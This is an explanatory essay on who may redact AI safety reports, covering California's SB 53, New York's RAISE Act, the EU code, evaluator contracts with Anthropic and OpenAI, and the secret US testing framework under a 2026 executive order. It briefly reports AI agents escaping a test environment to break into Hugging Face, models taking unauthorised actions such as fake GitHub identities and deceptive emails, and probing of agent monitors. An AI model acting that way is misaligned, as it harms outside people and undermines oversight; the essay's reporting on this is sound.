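Fear of misuse could justify redacting a pathogen's name in some of these companies' reports. But it hardly explains why SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosures for 813 of the 857 Chinese models, since a refusal-test score alone would give an attacker almost no help. More likely, developers don't publish because it takes work and invites criticism. Reed and his colleagues could criticize three companies' reports in such detail because those reports were among the most detailed available.

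## Who may redact an AI safety report

Until recently, no law made AI companies publish the results of their safety tests. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish summaries. New York will follow in January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that many of these developers have signed. In all three places, the company itself decides which sensitive passages to cut before publication.

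### Three rules for cutting

California's SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. When a large developer releases a new one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The redaction clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of any redaction, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years.

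New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to largely follow California's SB 53. The amended act has higher fines than SB 53 for repeat violations and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under the chapter on safety and security, a company that signs sends a report on each of its riskiest models to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The company publishes only a summary, and only if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. It may leave out of the summary any information that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

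| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company may cut | When necessary for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | Much as in California | When necessary to protect safeguards or sensitive commercial information |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office, which gets the fuller report |
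| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The maximum European penalty for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The bigger difference is that European officials have the fuller report from the start. Californian officials would presumably see the unredacted text only if they opened an investigation, and a published report with a few redactions gives them little reason to open one.

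Illinois has gone further than California in checking on developers. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). An auditor who could read the unredacted report could also check whether the redactions were necessary.

### "Necessary", with no number

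None of these rules sets a probability of harm, or an increase in risk, that would justify a redaction. The nuclear rule for UCNI does at least allow withholding only if publication would make theft, sabotage or another listed misuse *significantly* more likely. Under SB 53, redactions must be "necessary", so a company can't delete a page if deleting one prompt would do, but the law sets no minimum for the danger. A prompt that would raise the yearly risk of an attack by 1 in 10 and one that would raise it by 1 in 10 million could both qualify for redaction.

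A company can redact a trade secret without showing that publishing it would endanger the public. Information is a trade secret partly because competitors don't have it, so publishing it destroys the secret and redacting it is always "necessary". The clause also doesn't require the company to weigh the benefit of publishing. The Defense Department must consider the public interest before it withholds information about its infrastructure, but an AI company in California can redact even the fact readers most need if that fact is a trade secret.

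Omitting a detail from a Californian report is easier than redacting it. The law asks for summaries of the risk assessments, and leaving a detail out of a summary is arguably not a redaction, so the company would not have to describe or justify the omission, or keep the omitted detail for five years. The main protection against this is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

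Companies could fill these gaps by announcing in advance what they will cut and why. Their published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, are not a promising start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

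Two of the findings bear directly on redaction. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also kept discretion over important decisions with phrases like "as appropriate". A company that hasn't settled how much risk is acceptable can't say how much added risk justifies a redaction. The low scores partly result from comparing a new industry with old ones, as the researchers acknowledge, and companies have had a year to revise their frameworks.

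### Who controls an outsider's report

SB 53's redaction clause covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. When an outside evaluator writes the report, the evaluator's contract with the developer determines what the evaluator can publish.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. An evaluator could publish research from the work only after OpenAI had approved it in writing. The contract's terms were confidential, as was anything the evaluator discovered by using an unreleased model, so an evaluator would also have needed permission to warn readers about those terms. OpenAI said it reviewed texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cited several reports that evaluators had published after such a review.

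In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", and his company endorsed their "editorial independence".

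Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies represented were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord included independent evaluation among its four safety measures but did not settle how evaluators should work or what they could publish. Trump called it only "morally binding". More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

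In October Reuters reported that the companies were privately seeking much more control than these promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position.

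Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports, but it did want to redact confidential information and would let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

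On 15 October Anthropic announced terms of access for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

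Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, though it can still require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A company that redacts too much therefore risks public criticism from its evaluator, whereas under SB 53 only the company describes its redactions.

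Evaluators who are new to Anthropic get less freedom to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose virology test appears in the last section, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. A veto seems least necessary here because a review of one chapter exposes few secrets, though it is reasonable to be cautious with a newcomer who has inside access.

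Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as computing and training information, is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see that material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. Anthropic compares one evaluator, METR, to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its ability to publish, since examiners' reports on individual banks normally stay confidential. Examiners also work for the government and can demand documents by law, whereas METR is there by invitation and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

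### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, and its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests models for faults such as deception.

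| Arrangement | Who controls the text | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contract excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI approves it | Anything confidential, including results from unreleased models | Nothing without permission |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic approves it | Whatever it does not approve | Only what Anthropic approves |
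| Anthropic and METR | METR | Material in narrow, agreed categories | Whether the cuts were justified |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the limits affected the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions |

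OpenAI's new terms are clearly better than its old ones, but "non-public information" covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside the company. The terms also ban publishing results about internal-only models, which include some of the most important findings. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before anyone outside can test it, and an outside opinion matters most during that period.

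Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published in an official report. But if an employee warns of a problem that left no documents, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

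Several researchers thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to.

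Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher, arguing that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, and thezvi writes that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. They have a grievance, and OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss them. But employees who saw the firings may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, whatever the contract allows.

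### What the companies have cut so far

Some early redactions were modest. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and found the cuts in the public version "justified on balance" and accurately marked. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had a version of Anthropic's February risk report with five passages that were missing from the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

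For the Hugging Face report that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, sent investigators to OpenAI, at first for two days and eventually for six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters found that OpenAI had redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. They also admitted that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting took account of the risk that a harsh process would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

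That admission is to their credit, but it makes their statement about the cuts harder to interpret. An evaluator who wants to come back next year has a reason to accept a doubtful redaction and to use a milder word when OpenAI suggests one. Readers also can't see what an evaluator decided not to write.

On 5 November METR published a much more heavily redacted report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed staff to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to make each new model safe. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the report's main finding that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

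METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic said the cuts targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redaction summary at the top of the report describes the extent of the cuts but does not assess whether they were fair.

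The table is a good idea because it lets readers see which parts of the argument rest on trust. But trust is a poor substitute for this evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. An outside evaluator can vouch for a fact that is clear once seen, such as whether a test took place. When experts could disagree about what the evidence means, other experts need to see it, and METR's own team had some disagreements. METR estimated the speed-up at about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

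The evaluators' access was still useful in a way that no public document could be. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report as METR's report described them. The public version called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was technically accurate, but even without any redaction it made the speed-up seem further from 2 than the private text supported.

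### Facts that are both trade secrets and safety evidence

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts on the day METR's report came out, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made it harder for others to check METR's work, but thought it would be wrong to publish exactly what was driving the speed-up. He said the information was commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing it.

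Publishing a method for improving AI models could add risk. If the method lets one company improve its models twice as fast, publication could let ten companies do the same. The added risk depends on how many companies already know the method. Close rivals use AI heavily in their own research and have probably found many of the same methods, so they would gain less than developers further behind, who may also have the weakest safeguards.

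Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold information, as OpenAI did when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Anthropic does better on some of the checks suggested for that case, since it showed the evidence to a body that doesn't compete with it and described the danger it feared. It was also about to go public, which gave it another reason to guard its methods. But fast progress would presumably please investors, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic had a commercial reason to hide the speed-up itself.

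The trouble is that the facts that would help a rival are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

| Fact | What it tells the public | What it tells a rival | What the company could publish instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement | How soon new dangers may arrive | How far behind the rival is | A rounded figure with a range |
| Causes of the speed-up | Whether it is likely to continue | What to copy | The rough share due to AI, without the methods |
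| Remaining bottlenecks | Whether progress will stall | Where to spend money | Whether any serious bottleneck remains |
| Gaps in monitoring AI agents | Whether the company would notice one misbehaving | Little | The gap, once the company has closed it |

McCandlish's argument is a good reason to redact the causes and the bottlenecks, but a weaker reason to redact the rate of improvement, because knowing the rate wouldn't show a rival how to match it. Yet Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Those estimates might have revealed something about unreleased models, but Anthropic could have said so without disclosing what it was.

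In November OpenAI released data on how well its models have predicted text over time, which thezvi welcomed as an excellent sign. Outsiders can use such data to see how quickly a company is progressing without learning its methods, so it seems possible to publish more about the rate of progress than Anthropic allowed.

Gaps in monitoring are the easiest to deal with. METR found several in its first assessment inside Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past the system that watches the company's AI agents. An unfixed gap is much like a software flaw, so it is sensible to withhold its details until the company fixes it or a deadline passes. Trade secrets have no such deadline, and under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts they stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

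### Narrower grounds for cutting

Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise for assessments inside companies. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see it first and have a "narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information", but the evaluator would keep editorial control so the developer couldn't cut findings simply because they were unfavourable. The evaluator would also state whether any redactions mattered to the conclusions. To reduce the risk of leaks, developers could supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off site, and make them wait before working for a competitor.

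These precautions address the companies' biggest worry, that evaluators will leave knowing their secrets, and require no cuts to the report. Anthropic and OpenAI have already adopted some of them, so the two companies have less need for a broad right to redact the report.

A ban on cutting unfavourable findings resembles the rule that officials must not use the UCNI label to avoid embarrassment. The ban on cutting findings is easier to enforce, because the evaluator has read the passage and can object. But it still concerns motive, and a company could cut mostly unfavourable findings for good reasons. Suppose a report rests on ten pieces of evidence, six suggesting danger and four suggesting safety, and four of the six suggesting danger contain real trade secrets. After the cuts, readers see two pieces suggesting danger and four suggesting safety. The evaluator could correct this by adding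 that all four missing pieces suggested danger, which would reveal almost nothing to a rival. Where the evidence is as ambiguous as METR found Anthropic's, the evaluator could give a count for each interpretation.

Who can read the unredacted report also matters. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including results on internal-only models that it may not publish. The committee can act on them, but it oversees the company whose secrets are at stake, and outsiders may never learn what it read. Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved concerns to go eventually to a government body. In Europe, the AI Office already receives companies' own reports and could receive the evaluators' too. In California, a company can keep the full text of its own report in its files until the five-year retention period ends.

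## The US government's unpublished framework for testing AI models

California requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their own safety tests. The federal government tests many of the same models, but since June 2026 it has withheld from the public the rules of its new testing scheme and most of its findings.

### What the order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A legal summary on Mondaq traces the order to the hacking abilities of that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

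The order's full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 has three parts:

- Part (a) tells officials to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Officials share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
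- Part (b) sets up a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.
- Part (c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for an AI model.

The phrase "as appropriate" lets officials decide what to share, so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning how it scored. The tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework.

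In the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that gives its partners a model two months before the public would therefore give it to the government up to three months before the public.

Part (c) limits only section 3, not other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models, and by the end of June the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would have noticed both actions. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials leave out cannot sue under it.

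### Reports that stopped

Before the order, the main government body testing AI models was CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department. It published some of its findings, such as its comparison of the safeguards on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in the Hindustan Times. White House officials also had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

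Officials finished the framework around 1 August. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre, now called CAISSI, had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent head. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

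Fear of misuse is a weak reason to stop reports like the one on GLM-5.2, because the report would save an attacker little time but warns companies that offer the model to customers.

### Seven pages that few people have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said that things being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The next day, White House staff went through the framework with the three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia.

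Some of the framework leaked within hours. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing sources, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for the company's own employees. A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding open models.

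The framework reportedly limits employees' access to unreleased models, though outsiders can't tell whether it does. If it does, the limit could matter a good deal, because it would be one of the few rules anywhere that covers companies' internal use of their own models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that earlier proposals for governing AI often missed such use.

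Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the result of a review or confirm that one took place. People know that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of participating companies, the legal authority for the scheme, and the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days, and the group sued on 1 September. In its complaint, the group said it wanted only "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

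The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of it was blacked out. The pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a letter and an index describing each record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House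 Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises both. The office withheld all 30 records, which totalled 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

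The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms at all. It also shows that officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the framework existed.

### Four exemptions

The office did not use Exemptions 2 or 7(F), under which courts had decided the cases about explosives and flood maps. The four exemptions it chose each protect something different.

**Exemption 1** covers information that officials have properly classified. The office wrote that disclosing the records "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This wording falls between that for Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage").

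The bigger difficulty is the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may classify a document after someone requests it if a senior official takes part in the decision, so classifying the framework later isn't necessarily improper. But the text was finished in July, and a judge could reasonably ask what had made it dangerous by October. People also normally need a security clearance to receive classified information. If the AI companies' staff had none, the officials who emailed them the partner lists either mishandled secrets or did not consider the lists secret at the time.

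**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects from disclosure. The office relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which tells agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with them. A report about a software flaw would fit that description. On an ordinary reading, a list of approved customers is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure, and the government wrote the framework itself rather than receiving it from a company.

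**Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government. The office says officials drew the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This is a natural use of the exemption, but the exemption protects companies from competitors and has little to do with misuse. It also fits the customer lists better than officials' decisions about which customers to approve. If a company submits 60 customers and officials approve 40, the choice of those 40 came from the government.

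**Exemption 5** protects communications within the government, including legal advice and discussion that comes before a decision. It fits the draft order well, since the index describes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But the draft is the only record the office offered on the programmes' legal authority, so the public has no document setting out that authority. The signed order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".

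Exemption 5 fits the final framework badly. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that the exemption does not protect an agency's "working law", meaning the rules the agency actually applies, and officials had shown the document to several companies by August. The office also claimed the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, but a rulebook for outsiders is hard to describe as a communication with the President.

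One valid exemption is enough to withhold a record, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three that the office applied to the framework. Exemption 1 will probably matter most, because judges usually defer to officials on national security. The group may have a better chance of winning a partial release. The office says it cannot separate any releasable passage from the 60 pages, which is hard to believe of a document that explains to companies how to volunteer. In October a judge refused to accept a similar claim from the tax agency without a better description of the records. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the office's reasons for withholding the framework.

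### Secret tests, secret thresholds, secret rules

The office treated the framework as a unit, but it contains three kinds of information that would help an attacker to very different degrees.

| | Test questions | Threshold | Rules of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order classify it? | Yes | Probably | No |
| What an attacker could gain | Techniques, perhaps unfixed flaws, and a guide to what the NSA knows | A hint of which abilities worry the government | Little, apart from where models are stored and who holds them |
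| What secrecy costs the public | A check on whether the tests work | A way to tell which models get a review | Knowledge of who decides, and on what grounds |
| What officials could publish | Subject areas and the effort spent | A description in words | Nearly all of it |

There are strong reasons to keep the questions secret. Some may contain working attacks, and publishing them would make it easy for a developer to train a model to fail a hacking test, even though the model may still be able to hack. Carmakers know the government's crash tests in advance, but designing cars to pass them does some good because a car that protects a dummy usually protects a person too.

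A threshold is less sensitive than the test itself. In a compulsory scheme, a developer who knew the line was 70 points out of 100 might weaken a model from 71 to 69 to avoid a month's delay. In a voluntary scheme, the developer can decline to take part, so keeping the number secret prevents very little evasion. The number is also of little use to an attacker who can't see the test. The Commerce Department published the threshold in its 2025 rule on model weights, though that threshold measured computing power, which reveals nothing about methods of attack. The order lets developers ask officials whether a model is covered, so the companies with the most reason to game the threshold can already learn roughly where it is.

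Publishing a sentence such as "the model can break into well-defended systems without human help" would reveal what sort of model the framework covers. As far as the leaks show, the framework's wording is vaguer. If so, officials may not yet have a precise definition to withhold.

The rules cover how a company submits a model, who reviews it, what confidentiality the government promises and how officials choose partners. Most of this seems of little use to an attacker. A few details, such as the location of the secure environment, might help a thief, but officials could cut them. The Energy Secretary must use the minimum restrictions when withholding nuclear information, and the same duty here would require officials to cut those details rather than withhold the whole document. The press has already reported much of the rest, so publishing the official text would add even less risk.

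### What the government could argue

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The White House has given little more detail in public, so the strongest version of its case has to be reconstructed.

One reason to keep the tests secret is that a foreign intelligence service that saw the questions would learn which attack methods the NSA recognises and, from the gaps, which ones it may not. Even a general description of the threshold might show how much hacking ability the government thinks its own networks can withstand.

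The partner list is also sensitive because every organisation on it has a powerful hacking tool before the public does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 10,000 large organisations have an unreleased model. A thief who picked targets at random would have to try about 50 before finding one that had the model, but a published list would make that search unnecessary. The list could also help attackers find weaker targets, because a power company missing from it may be less well defended. However, Anthropic had itself named Apple, Google and JPMorganChase as partners in April, so a thief could already identify some targets.

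The government also depends on companies to submit models voluntarily. If companies feared that customer lists or unreleased capabilities would become public, some might stop, and the government would lose its early view of the models it most needs to see.

These are good reasons to hide the questions, the current partners and anything a company submitted in confidence. They don't apply to the rules, which companies could obey just as easily if they were public. The reasons also weaken with time. The oldest email dates from June, and OpenAI has since sold stronger models to the public, so a list of who had early access to a June model would now be little use to a thief.

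The White House has been more open about another voluntary arrangement. On 3 December it published dates that the signers of September's AI accord had agreed to, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. These commitments concern internal controls and involve no classified tests, but publishing them doesn't seem to have driven away any of the signers.

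### Accountability and favouritism

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the President to publish the framework. Their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but insists on publication of the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". In an August letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), a group of senators asked for an unclassified account of the administration's policy, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would suit the framework, since the order already puts the classified tests and the voluntary scheme in separate paragraphs.

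Critics worry most about the power this gives officials, who help decide which organisations get a valuable product first, using secret criteria. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that Congress cannot oversee such a programme, that courts cannot review decisions they can't identify, and that an excluded company will never know why it was excluded. The coalition adds that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. Small developers may not be able to tell whether their models qualify, and customers may come to prefer models that appear to have the government's approval.

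The charge of favouritism has less evidence behind it. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. Nobody has shown that a donation bought early access to a model, and Anthropic helped to review the draft despite having feuded with the administration. But under the present secrecy, outsiders cannot tell an honest selection from a corrupt one, and only the government can show which it is.

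Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the scheme amounted to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". His claim goes further than the text of the order, which bans licensing, but that ban is hard to check while the rules are secret. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to put oversight in a civilian agency, objected for nearly the opposite reason. She said AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

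### The British institute publishes, and loses a model

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same models and tells the public more. After it examined Claude Mythos Preview, a minister announced that its researchers considered the model the most capable at cyberattacks of any they had evaluated, and that it was the first to complete the institute's simulated network exercise, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Banks and utilities could learn from the announcement how seriously to take the model, without the details of the exercise being revealed.

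The institute has published embarrassing results too. Nolan reports that during its tests in July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute disclosed that it had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards. Other testers can learn from this to watch their network connections, while the disclosure is of almost no use to an attacker.

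TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic released the model on 1 September without first letting the British institute test it, although comparable American organisations had access. According to the *Financial Times*, this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American developers, though this case involved only one model from one company.

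Anthropic has not explained the decision, and nothing suggests that it was punishing the institute for publishing. The June export order may have made the company cautious. The framework could also be a reason if it gives American agencies priority over foreign governments. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.
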